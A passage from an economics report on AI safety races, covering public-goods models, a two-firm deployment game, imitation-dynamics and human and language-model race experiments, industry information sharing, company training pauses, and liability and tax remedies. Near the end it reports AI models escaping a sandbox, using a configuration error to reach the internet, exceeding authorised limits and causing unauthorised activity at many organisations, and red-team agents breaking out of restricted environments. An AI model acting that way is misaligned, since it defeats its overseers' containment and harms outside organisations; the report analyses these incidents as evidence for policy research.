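If only the largest contribution matters, one developer provides 6 units and the others provide none. The provider's payoff is 36 and each free rider's is 54, so each developer would prefer that another be the provider. Their combined payoff would be highest if the provider supplied 9 units.

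The last column of the table adds the public, on the assumption that it gains ten times as much as one developer.

| What decides the level of safety | Level the developers reach separately | Best level for the three developers | Best level when the public's benefit counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total | 9 | 10.8 | 11.7 |
| The weakest contribution | Anything from 0 to 6 | 6 | 9.8 |
| The best contribution | 6 | 9 | 11.1 |

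The figures match Hirshleifer's general result that the weakest-link rule makes the shortage of a public good much smaller than in the usual case, while the best-shot rule makes it worse. He used the weakest-link rule to explain why disasters bring out unselfish behaviour. When a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty, nobody can count on others to make up for their own failure. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the theory on people who chose in sequence and found strong support for it.

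Developers that choose without seeing one another's precautions may do less well. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg study a weakest-link game in which players know only their own costs. The game has several equilibria, and even the best is inefficient. A developer with low costs may hold back on precautions because it suspects that a rival with higher costs will set the overall level of safety anyway.

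### Accidents and alignment research

Catastrophic accidents come closest to the weakest-link case if any developer's system can harm everyone. Suppose two developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a third has a 20% chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 22%. Eliminating the first two developers' risk would lower that chance only to 20%, while halving the third's risk would lower it to about 12%.

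One developer's caution also reduces the overall risk more when its rivals are cautious. If each of its two rivals has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, a developer that cuts its own risk by 10 percentage points lowers the overall risk by 9.8 points. If each rival has a 50% chance, the same cut lowers the overall risk by only 2.5 points. This is why recklessness can sustain itself in Polborn's model, where the least restrained technology determines the danger to everyone.

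A minimum standard suits the weakest-link case because it raises the lowest contribution, which matters most. The signatories of the White House Accord have promised such standards for their internal controls. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, these controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". But only six companies signed, and a developer that did not sign could be the weakest link.

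Alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, is harder to classify. Hirshleifer expected the best-shot rule to apply when there is a single prize of overwhelming importance and anyone's effort might secure it. A method that solved alignment for every system would fit that description, and free riding would be at its worst. If progress depends on many partial results, total effort matters more. Nobody yet knows which description is more accurate. A developer that expects to build the most advanced system first has less scope to free ride, since it may need a solution before its rivals do.

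A published safety method protects people only if developers use it. Using it is a precaution, so safety depends partly on the weakest link, the developer that takes the least care. If the method slows development, a developer in a race may skip it despite having paid nothing for the research.

### Two firms that can hurry or wait

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models racing and free riding in one game. Two identical firms each decide whether to deploy an AI technology in the first of two periods or wait until the second. Each technology is unsafe with probability λ. The firms' risks may be correlated, with correlation ρ, because many AI systems build on similar foundations. If ρ is 0, the safety of one technology is independent of the other's, and if ρ is 1, both are safe or both are unsafe.

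A firm alone in the market earns 1 per period from a safe technology. An unsafe technology causes a catastrophe in the period when it is deployed. The firm then bears a liability, L, and society suffers the total harm, D, which may be much larger. Two firms that deploy together split the market, so each gets half the profit or bears half the liability. Deployment reveals whether a technology is safe, and a firm withdraws an unsafe one before it can do more harm.

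A firm that waits runs a beta test. A safe technology always passes, and the test detects an unsafe one with probability β. Only the firm sees the result, but it also sees what happened to its rival if the rival deployed early. Waiting risks giving the rival a first-mover advantage. If a firm enters early with a safe technology and its rival joins in the second period, the early entrant keeps a market share k, which is more than half. Choi and colleagues attribute this advantage to user data, AI systems that help build their successors, and customers' switching costs.

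They compare the firms' choices with those that would maximize the firms' joint profit. The table applies their formulas to firms with perfectly correlated risks and a k of 70%. Both periods count equally, and liability equals one period's profit, which is 100.

| Chance of being unsafe | Unsafe technologies the test detects | Each firm's payoff if both deploy early | Payoff from deploying early alone | Payoff from waiting while the rival deploys | Each firm's payoff if both wait |
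|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 95% | 19.0 | 24.2 | 13.8 | 20.4 |
| 57% | 95% | 14.5 | 16.1 | 12.9 | 18.7 |
| 60% | 80% | 10.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| 75% | 90% | −12.5 | −32.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 |

At a 54% risk, each firm does best by deploying early, whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both waited. Choi and colleagues call this prisoner's dilemma a race to the bottom.

At 57%, a firm does better by waiting if its rival waits (18.7 against 16.1) and by deploying if its rival deploys (14.5 against 12.9), so both waiting and both deploying are equilibria. If each firm expects the other to deploy, both deploy for fear of missing out, even though both would prefer that neither did. They do so partly because two firms that deploy together also share the expected first-period loss.

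At 60%, with a less accurate test, the prisoner's dilemma is reversed. Each firm waits whatever its rival does, because it would rather learn from the rival's deployment than risk its own, yet both would earn slightly more if both deployed early. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. At 75%, both firms wait, which is also the best joint outcome for them.

The general pattern is similar. With the same liability and a k of 70%, a race to the bottom can occur when the risk is between 50% and about 58%, and insufficient entry can occur when it is between 58% and about 73%. Competition causes no distortion above that range, or below 50%, where early deployment is profitable at once and the firms would also choose it jointly. Each distortion is possible in its range for some combination of test accuracy and correlation. For perfectly correlated firms with a given test, only one of the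 two can occur. In the example, a race can occur if the test detects more than about 85% of unsafe technologies, and insufficient entry can occur if it detects fewer.

The ranges also assume that firms choose the better equilibrium when there are two. If they don't, fear of missing out can cause a race at risk levels where the problem would otherwise be too little entry, and even between firms whose risks are uncorrelated.

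The 50% risk threshold is high because liability is set equal to one period's profit. Distortions become possible above a risk of 1/(1 + L), where L is liability as a multiple of that profit, so a liability of 19 times the profit lowers the threshold to 5%.

### Similar technology

When firms use similar technology, both distortions generally become more likely. A first mover profits from its advantage only if its rival also turns out to be safe and enters the market. Two similar technologies are more likely to both be safe, so a firm that waits is more likely to face an established rival. With a perfect test, a 55% risk and a k of 80%, early deployment is the best response to a rival's early deployment at any correlation. Once the correlation exceeds about 0.53, it is also the best response to a rival that waits, so waiting together is no longer an equilibrium. But similarity also makes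 a rival's experience a better guide to a firm's own risk, which strengthens the reason to wait when tests are poor.

Choi and colleagues suggest that governments support open models, which anyone can download and adapt, to reduce first-mover advantages. They also suggest giving academics more computing power and data to encourage different approaches. These aims could conflict if many firms built on the same open model, since their systems would have more similar faults. Choi and colleagues think direct regulation based on risk may be justified because fear of missing out makes races possible in many more cases.

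### When waiting is good for everyone else

Insufficient entry hurts the firms but not necessarily society. At a 60% risk in the example, an agreement to deploy early would raise each firm's payoff from 9.2 to 10. It would also raise the chance of catastrophe from about 22% to 60%, because neither firm would test before deploying. Society would gain from the agreement only if the harm from a catastrophe were less than about 1.04 times the combined gain to firms and consumers from one period of safe use. Choi and colleagues show that if the harm is large enough and the two periods count equally, neither firm should deploy early. In that case, free riding benefits society by delaying deployment, unless the firms agree to deploy early. The right level of liability could align the firms' joint interest with society's.

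The model does not let the firms pool their test results, which could make them better off. At a 60% risk, if both waited and a failed test at either firm stopped both, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 22% to 2.4%, and each firm's payoff would rise from 9.2 to 18.8. Waiting together would then be best for the firms as well. At a 54% risk, pooling would raise the payoff from waiting together to 22.9, but a firm could still get 24.2 by deploying alone, so sharing information can solve the free-riding problem without stopping the race.

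These results depend on a firm being able to withdraw an unsafe technology. If it cannot, as Choi and colleagues note, early deployment loses its value as an experiment, because nobody can apply the lessons of a catastrophe that ends everything. In the model, firms also cannot spend money to make their technologies safer, so it covers free riding on experience but not on research or precautions.

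### What developers share and withhold

The main channel for sharing information among American developers is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), listed six member firms in testimony in June: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, sharing is voluntary, open only to members and narrow in scope. It covers vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards), threats such as attempts to steal models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

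In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either harmless or dangerous purposes. The update gives no figures for how much each firm contributed, so outsiders cannot tell whether some members receive information while contributing little. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier companies, which matters for weakest-link risks because SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are not members.

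Free riding is a small problem for this kind of information. A developer that has found a jailbreak can share it with little effort, and its rivals gain little commercially from knowing it. However, the agreement does not require developers to search for faults, and a firm that expects warnings from others may search less itself.

The published categories do not include release dates, research budgets or plans for training new models, which rivals would need to know to pace themselves. The Forum's legal arrangements also protect intellectual property and are meant to keep the exchanges within antitrust law. In a May issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer protections to encourage responsible sharing. The narrow exemption that Senators Banks and Schiff proposed would provide some of these protections. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by Asianet Newsable, the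 exemption is now part of the annual defence bill.

There is little evidence on how much safety research developers keep to themselves. The forum comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full sharing agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot see whether or how anyone enforces it. The comment also suggests that company lawyers and press officers might let researchers share work on extreme risks with other laboratories even when they would not let them publish it. Such private sharing would help members, but academics and smaller developers would not receive the research.

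In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's models for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026). This would resemble the pooling of test results, but it would cover only commercially available models, so testers would find faults after the public was already exposed to them.

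OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning a standards body modelled on the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Common standards could raise the weakest safety contribution among the members. A developer outside the body could still benefit from the members' caution without taking the same precautions.

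## What experiments and company conduct show

The models so far assume that developers work out their best choices, but a developer might instead copy what has worked for others. Researchers have modelled races between such imitators, and have since had people and language models play nearly the same game. All four studies described here share a co-author, The Anh Han of Teesside University, so they are not independent checks on the game's design.

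### Developers that copy success

In *To regulate or not*, two developers race over W rounds. A safe move costs a developer c and advances it one step, while an unsafe move costs nothing and advances it s steps (s > 1). Each round, the developers divide a small benefit, b, in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a large prize, B, which they share if they tie. A setback wipes out a developer's earnings, and its probability rises with the developer's share of unsafe moves, reaching p if every move is unsafe.

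Each developer in a simulated population of 100 follows one of three strategies. It always plays safe, always plays unsafe, or starts safe and then copies its rival's previous move. Now and then a developer with payoff f compares itself with another, whose payoff is g, and adopts the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(g − f)))

Here e is the mathematical constant and β measures how strongly payoffs influence imitation. If β is 0.1, a developer copies a strategy that earns 10 more than its own 73% of the time, and one that earns 10 less 27% of the time. Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random. The model predicts how often each strategy prevails in the long run.

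In a short race the prize matters far more than the benefits along the way. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast as two safe ones but keep their earnings only with probability 1 − p. Safety is therefore better for the pair if

p > 1 − 1/s

Imitation favours safety only at a higher risk. Suppose a developer is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. If it plays safe, it gets half the prize from the first and nothing from the second. If it plays unsafe, it gets the whole prize from the first and half from the second, s times as fast, unless it has a setback. Safe play earns more on average only if

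p > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s at 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, unsafe play spreads even though both developers would earn more if both played safe, so a rule that enforces safety helps them. With five developers, the lower threshold stays at 33% but the upper one rises to 94%, because a single unsafe developer can beat all the safe ones. The range in which a rule helps therefore widens as the number of rivals grows.

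Below 33%, unsafe play spreads and earns the pair more than safe play, so the same rule would slow useful work. The rule can also slow useful work in very long races, where the prize is too distant to matter. If b is 4, c is 1 and nobody monitors the developers, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones as long as p is below 50%. But developers that copy their rival's last move tend to displace unsafe ones once p exceeds 25%. Between 25% and 50%, developers are more careful than is most profitable, and *To regulate or not* recommends encouraging them to take risks.

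That recommendation depends on the payoff table assigning no risk of a setback to a developer that copies an unsafe rival, even though that developer plays unsafe in nearly every round. If it had the same risk as its rival, the 25% threshold would rise to 50% and the gap would disappear.

The model also measures welfare by the developers' average payoff, which excludes harm to outsiders. An extension lets a setback hurt the rival as well, but this leaves the thresholds for short races unchanged, because a safe developer that has lost the prize has little left to lose. If a disaster also harmed outsiders by ten times the value of the prize, the risk above which safety is better would fall from 33% to about 3%.

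### Developers with unequal influence

Every developer in that model is equally likely to compete with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* instead places developers in a network where most have a few rivals and a small number, called hubs, have many. The developers differ only in their connections, not in speed or cost.

In short races, unsafe play is much less common when some developers have many more connections than others than when all are equally connected. This holds even at risk levels where the equally connected population would need regulation. When the researchers make the best-connected developers always play safe, many others follow. In long races, one highly connected developer that always plays safe is usually enough to make a population of a thousand play safe, even where doing so costs the developers money.

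Hubs matter because they collect payoffs from many races at once, so other developers tend to copy them. Dividing each developer's payoff by its number of rivals removes most of the improvement. A regulator therefore cannot assume that restraining one large company will make the others careful. The few companies at the frontier of AI mostly compete with one another directly, so they resemble the equal population more than a network with hubs.

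### People playing for a £2 prize

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a version of the game on people. They recruited 471 participants online, and 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other participant, and after every round both players saw both companies' moves, earnings, progress and risk.

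A safe move advanced a player one step and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. If both players chose safe moves in a round, each earned 2p, and if both chose unsafe moves, each earned 4p. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 4.8p and the safe one 1.2p. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won £2, or the two split it if they were level. A winner then lost everything with a probability equal to their share of unsafe moves multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. Only the cap differed between the three groups.

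The researchers registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected unsafe moves to be less common with a 90% cap than with a 60% cap, but their share was almost the same under both. They also expected participants' willingness to take risks, which they measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it did not.

They added the 10% cap after seeing how the first participants behaved. That group played unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation, which is a small to moderate difference. (A figure caption in the preprint reports the opposite, but the averages and test statistics agree that unsafe play was highest at 10%.)

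The payoffs may explain why the cap mattered so little. In a race of nine rounds, two players who always play safe get £1.18 each. If one of them makes a single unsafe move and the other does not react, the player who made it wins outright and can expect £2.06 with a 60% cap and £1.99 with a 90% cap. The higher cap mainly penalizes repeated unsafe play, but a player can win with just one unsafe move.

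*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) calculated what an imitation model of this game predicts at its standard settings. The table compares those predictions with what people did from the second round on.

| Cap on the setback risk | Participants | Unsafe moves by people | Unsafe moves predicted by the imitation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 99% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 98% |
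| 90% | 136 | 56% | 2% |

People did not switch from haste to caution as the model predicts. The model comes closest to their average behaviour when β is only 0.01, which means a player copies a strategy earning 10 units more just 52% of the time. Payoffs hardly guide behaviour at that setting, so the fit is weak support for the theory.

### Matching a rival and falling behind

The experiment's main findings come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han ran after their predictions failed. The clearest finding is that people were more likely to play unsafe after their rival did. When a player had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move next were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had played unsafe as if the rival had played safe. For example, a player with a 45% chance of playing unsafe after a rival's safe move would have about a 61% chance after a rival's unsafe move.

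This estimate shrinks when the analysis accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others from the start. The odds are then about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent matching may therefore come from pairs in which both players tended to choose unsafe moves anyway.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. After a round in which both players had been safe, a player's odds of making an unsafe move were about 34% higher for each step they were behind. This result is barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). In a simpler analysis that ignores previous moves, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play unsafe. Unsafe moves put players ahead, so the leaders probably include many who regularly take risks.

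If laggards do take more risk, that fits Stafford and colleagues' model, in which a hostile follower gambles, better than it fits the patent-race models in which followers give up. But participants had nothing to gain by giving up, because research had no running cost and only the winner could suffer a setback.

### Language models in the same game

Pham and colleagues gave the two-player game to seven commercial language models. The models differed far more from one another than the human groups did. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%, while three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People averaged 56% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, but they responded differently to their rivals. The rival's previous move was by far the best predictor of what people did next, but it was almost no help in predicting what GPT-5.4-nano did.

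When the prompt described a company's executive as very willing to take risks rather than very unwilling, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The result depends so heavily on the prompt's wording that it cannot show how a real executive would respond to competition.

A model may also give valid answers without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues report a detailed test of this only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. The seven commercial models in the study may understand the game better.

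Two of the models also played in larger groups, which bears on whether more rivals reduce safety.

| Number of players | Unsafe moves by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe moves by GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as the group grew. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of rivalry.

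### How far the results apply to companies

Every participant in the human experiment had a rival, and the researchers varied only the risk. The experiment therefore cannot show that competition made anyone act less safely. Showing this would require comparing the participants with people who developed the same technology alone, against more rivals, or for a smaller prize.

The experiment also differed from most race models in that a setback hurt only the winner who had taken the risks. It therefore leaves out the externality that makes racing a wider problem, which is the harm to careful rivals and bystanders.

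A company's board may take weeks to decide, with advice from engineers and lawyers, and the sums involved could ruin the company. The board might be more careful than a participant with two minutes to make a decision about £2, or it might feel more pressure to keep up with rivals. Participants also saw every move immediately, whereas a company may not learn what its rival did until months later, and may become careless because it wrongly suspects that its rival has been.

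The habit of matching a rival is the experimental result most likely to carry over to companies. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that people often behave this way in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, so it does not depend on this game. If companies did the same, one careless release could lead to others, but visible restraint could also spread. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium relies on the same kind of response. The experiments cannot be used to estimate how large the effect would be among AI developers.

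### A dropped pledge and several pauses

Companies' behaviour in 2026 is mixed evidence for these models. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February it replaced that policy with one under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is close to the 2013 model's prediction that, when capabilities are public, the leader is more careful the further ahead it is. The employees who signed the July statement on pacing described the same competitive pressure.

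The change supports the models, but a company can drop a promise to pause without spending less on safety. It may also have had reasons besides competition, such as finding the original wording impractical. Or it may have decided that stopping would only let a less careful rival take the lead, a motive that matches Tan's saviour premium and is itself a product of the race.

OpenAI slowed its own development, which no developer would do in a simple prisoner's dilemma. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably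 stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

These decisions count against any model in which developers ignore safety whenever they have a rival. In most race models, developers take too little care, which is compatible with short pauses. The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In Gan's calibration, an 11-day delay lowers a developer's chance of winning from 33.3% to 32.7% if the three developers are level. Its expected payoff falls by about 1%, so the pause would be worthwhile for a purely selfish developer if it raised the chance of avoiding a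 catastrophe by that much.

A pause of many months would be better evidence against the models, particularly if rivals kept training and the developer had found no specific fault to repair. Shelving a model costs more than an 11-day pause, but an agent that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, and the downstream firms in Tsoy's model would pay a supplier to fix it.

### Other reasons to pause

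A developer might pause for reasons unrelated to its rivals, or because pressure from rivals was low enough to allow it. These explanations lead to different predictions about when pauses start and end.

| Reason for pausing | When a pause should start | When it should end |
|---|---|---|
| Legal liability | After harm to someone who could sue | When the developer can show that it took reasonable care |
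| Reputation | When customers or staff learn of an incident, or soon will | When they are reassured |
| Security | When the developer finds that it cannot contain its systems, even if nobody else knows | When it has repaired the fault |
| A comfortable lead | When rivals are far behind | When a rival gets close |
| A rival's restraint | After a rival pauses | When the rival resumes |

The September pause fits the security explanation best. It began with a containment fault, and during the pause OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, restricted internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

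Concerns about liability and reputation could also have contributed to the pause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Each was a possible claimant or unhappy customer. Fixing the fault would have reduced the security, liability and reputation problems together, so the date training resumed doesn't reveal how much each one mattered. A pause over a fault that had harmed nobody and was unknown outside the company would be evidence that security alone was the motive.

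It is harder to argue that OpenAI paused because it was far enough ahead that the delay would not hurt it. Leading laboratories often overtake one another, as Arbel and Tokson observed, and even with a lead of a few weeks, an 11-day pause would have given up some of that advantage. If a lead did explain the pauses, that would support the race models, since it would imply that OpenAI would have been less careful with a rival close behind.

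OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in August. Each may have been responding to the other, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, or both may have been responding to what they had learned about the danger of their agents. If they were matching each other, one company's decision to resume should have led the other to resume sooner, even if it still had faults to fix. The public accounts contain too little detail about Anthropic's timing to check this.

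The pauses therefore show that danger to a developer's own business can outweigh a few weeks of progress. They are much weaker evidence of how developers would respond to dangers that mainly threaten others, for which the race models predict the largest shortfall in care.

### Data that could identify the effect of competition

To find out whether competition reduces safety investment, an economist would first need to measure that investment the same way at several developers over several years. Useful measures include the share of computing power used for safety research, the number of staff who work on it, and the days of testing before each release. Both shares and totals matter, because a race could increase a developer's budget so that safety spending rises while its share falls. Someone outside the companies would have to decide what counts as safety, or developers could relabel other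 work as safety work.

The economist would also need competition to change for reasons unrelated to danger, as it might after a rival's unexpected release or a supply failure that delayed one company's chips. Simply comparing close races with relaxed ones could mislead, because races may become close just when systems become more dangerous, and developers might then test more because of the danger alone.

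Suppose a surprise release threatens one developer's main product but barely affects a second developer, which sells to different customers. If the first then cuts its testing from 60 days to 40 and the second from 60 to 55, the 15-day difference estimates the effect of competition. This assumes that testing at the two companies would otherwise have changed by the same amount. A supply failure would isolate the effect of competition better than a release, because developers also learn from a rival's new model what is possible and how dangerous it might be.

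Only about half a dozen companies work at the frontier, so even good records would provide few cases to compare. With so few, a change of leadership at one company could be mistaken for an effect of competition. Data on smaller developers, or on industries such as aviation and medicine where companies also trade speed against safety, would add cases but be less relevant to catastrophic risk.

*To regulate or not* cited the lack of accessible data as a reason for building a model. The two later experiments do not supply the missing data, because neither varied competition while holding the rest of the game fixed, and the news reports of company pauses contain no comparable figures on safety spending. A laboratory experiment could cheaply provide part of the evidence by randomly assigning people to develop alone or against a rival, with the same payoff for speed and the same risk. The company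 data would have to come from the developers, or from auditors and evaluators with access to their records.

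## Liability, taxes and mandates compared with coordination

A government can make a race less dangerous without any agreement among the developers by making them pay for disasters, taxing speed, subsidising safety or setting legal limits. These remedies change different parts of a developer's payoff, so they require different information and fail in different ways.

### Making the winner pay for a disaster

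In the earlier speed-share model, a developer that puts a share x of its budget into speed causes a disaster with probability x if it wins. Suppose that the law now makes it pay damages worth L prizes for a disaster, whether or not it was negligent. It already loses the prize in a disaster, so its total loss rises from one prize to 1 + L. Developer i's expected payoff becomes

V × (xᵢ/Σxⱼ) × (1 − (1 + L)xᵢ)

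Dividing every speed share by 1 + L leaves the chances of winning unchanged and restores the original formula. The equilibrium risk is therefore the original one divided by 1 + L:

x = (n − 1) / ((2n − 1)(1 + L))

| Damages, in prizes | Risk with two developers | Risk with three | Risk with five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 40% | 44% |
| 1 | 17% | 20% | 22% |
| 3 | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| 9 | 3% | 4% | 4% |

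Liability does not change the developers' expected payoff in this model. With three developers and a prize of 100, each can expect 20 at any level of damages. When L is 3, the winner keeps the prize 90% of the time instead of 60%, and the increase in the expected prize equals the expected damages.

A court also needs to establish only who caused the disaster and how much harm it did, not how fast each developer went.

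### Harm that nobody can collect

A developer cannot pay more than it owns. If the law sets damages at nine times the value of the prize, but each of three developers has assets worth only as much as the prize, they behave as if L were 1, and the risk is 20% instead of 4%. Liability could not be enforced after human extinction, because no claimants or courts would remain.

The legal economist Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation in a 1984 article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*. Liability works better when firms know more than regulators about the risks and the cost of precautions. It is also cheaper to run, because courts act only after harm has occurred. Regulation works better when a firm could not pay for all the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit, for example because nobody could trace the harm to it. AI developers know more about their systems than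 regulators do, but a catastrophe would exceed any firm's assets, so Shavell's analysis supports regulating the largest risks and leaving smaller accidents mainly to the courts.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. This would extend liability to catastrophes too costly for a developer to pay for. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs 100,000, and a 10% chance of causing a near miss. If damages for a near miss were 10,000, the developer would expect to pay 1,000, the same as the expected harm from the catastrophe. The proposal works best for dangers that usually cause near misses before a catastrophe. If a near miss were only as likely as the catastrophe, the damages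 would have to be 100,000, which the developer might again be unable to pay.

Weil also proposes that developers carry liability insurance. This would increase the damages they could pay, and an insurer could charge careful developers less. But if a policy covered all damages and every developer paid the same premium, going faster would cost a developer nothing extra and the risk in the model would return to 40%. Insurers may also refuse to provide this coverage. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, report that major insurers have tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies.

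Tan argues that liability can deter a developer even from risking extinction, because a developer deploying a system doesn't know whether a failure would be small enough for a court to punish or large enough to destroy the court. The same fault could cause either, so precautions taken to avoid paying damages would also reduce the risk of extinction. The argument is weaker for a fault that stays hidden until a system is powerful enough to do unlimited harm, since the developer would never expect to pay for it.

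To eliminate the suicide region in Tan's model, a liability paid only by the deploying player must equal twice the loss each player suffers in a catastrophe. In the earlier example, where each player loses 200, a liability of 400 raises the value at which players pre-empt each other from 12.5 to 112.5, the value at which a planner acting for both would deploy. A court might impose this liability on a company, but no court could reliably collect it from China or the United States, the players in Tan's main case.

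### Why the right liability may not stop a race

Making a firm pay for all the harm it does can make it too cautious, because it does not receive all the benefits it creates. Choi and colleagues show that a single firm deploys its technology at the right time if

external harm / liability = external benefit / profit

External harm is the part of the harm that the firm does not pay for, and external benefit is what consumers gain. Suppose that a safe technology earns the firm 100 and gives consumers 200, while an unsafe one does harm of 3,000. The right liability is 1,000, because the remaining 2,000 of external harm is then twice the firm's liability, just as the consumers' gain is twice the firm's earnings. In a single period, society gains from deployment if the risk is below 9.1%, and a firm liable for 1,000 uses the same threshold. A firm liable for the full 3,000 would hold back any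 technology with a risk above 3.2%.

With two firms, the same liability aligns their joint interest with society's, but each firm can still gain at the other's expense by deploying first. Suppose there is a 10% chance that both firms' technologies are unsafe and a 90% chance that both are safe, and a firm that waits can run a perfect test. A firm that deploys first keeps 70% of the market if its rival deploys later.

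| | Rival deploys early | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from deploying early | 40 | 53 |
| Payoff from waiting | 27 | 45 |

Both firms deploy early, and each gets 40 instead of 45. The chance of catastrophe is 10%, although testing would have reduced it to zero. The firms face the right penalty for harm, but the reward for being first outweighs it.

In this example, raising the liability above 1,260 would make waiting each firm's best choice whatever its rival did. But the regulator would need to know the size of the first-mover advantage to find that figure.

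### Taxes and developers' beliefs

A government can also charge developers before anything goes wrong, so the charge works even if they couldn't pay for a disaster. In the speed-share model with three developers and a prize of 100, a tax of 1.67 on each percentage point of budget put into speed lowers the risk from 40% to 10%. Each developer pays about 17 in tax whether it wins or loses, and its expected payoff falls from 20 to 13. The government must measure speed to collect the tax, while a court doesn't need to measure it to award damages.

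Another option is to tax the prize. In one of Gan's variations, the prize is only as large as the business that each developer keeps if it loses, instead of three times as large. Racing developers then cut their capability research from 50% of their computing power to 8%, and the risk falls from 75% to 49%. A tax that took two-thirds of the winner's extra profit would have this effect if the tax authority could separate that profit from the rest. The tax would have no effect in the speed-share model without liability, because developers in that model have only the prize at stake.

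A Pigouvian tax is a charge equal to the harm an activity does to others. Guerreiro and colleagues study such taxes for a single developer that may be more optimistic about its system than the regulator is. The developer can release the system to everyone or first test it on a limited number of users. If the developer and the regulator agree about the risks, a tax equal to the actual harm, collected afterwards, leads the developer to make the best choices for society.

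The tax fails if the regulator and the developer disagree about the chance of failure. Suppose a release is worth 100 to the developer, and a failure would do harm of 1,000, which the developer would pay in tax. The regulator puts the chance of failure at 20%, so it expects harm of 200 and would not want the release. The developer puts the chance at 5%, so it expects to pay only 50 and releases the system.

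An up-front tax of 200, based on the regulator's own estimate, would stop that release. But it would not lead to the right amount of testing, because an optimistic developer expects good results and so tests on too many people. Guerreiro and colleagues calculate a tax that corrects for this, as well as for any harm the developer expects to suffer itself. The regulator can set this tax only if it knows what the developer believes, and the developer has no reason to report its beliefs honestly, since it would pay less if it claimed to be pessimistic.

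Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend approval in two stages. The regulator first decides whether the developer may release the system or must test it on a limited group, and then uses any test results to decide whether to allow a wider release. In their model, this achieves the best outcome even if the regulator doesn't know the developer's beliefs. In an earlier version of the paper, they concluded that neither approval nor testing was enough alone, and that mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when testing was cheap. The case for approval alone therefore depends on how economists model the problem.

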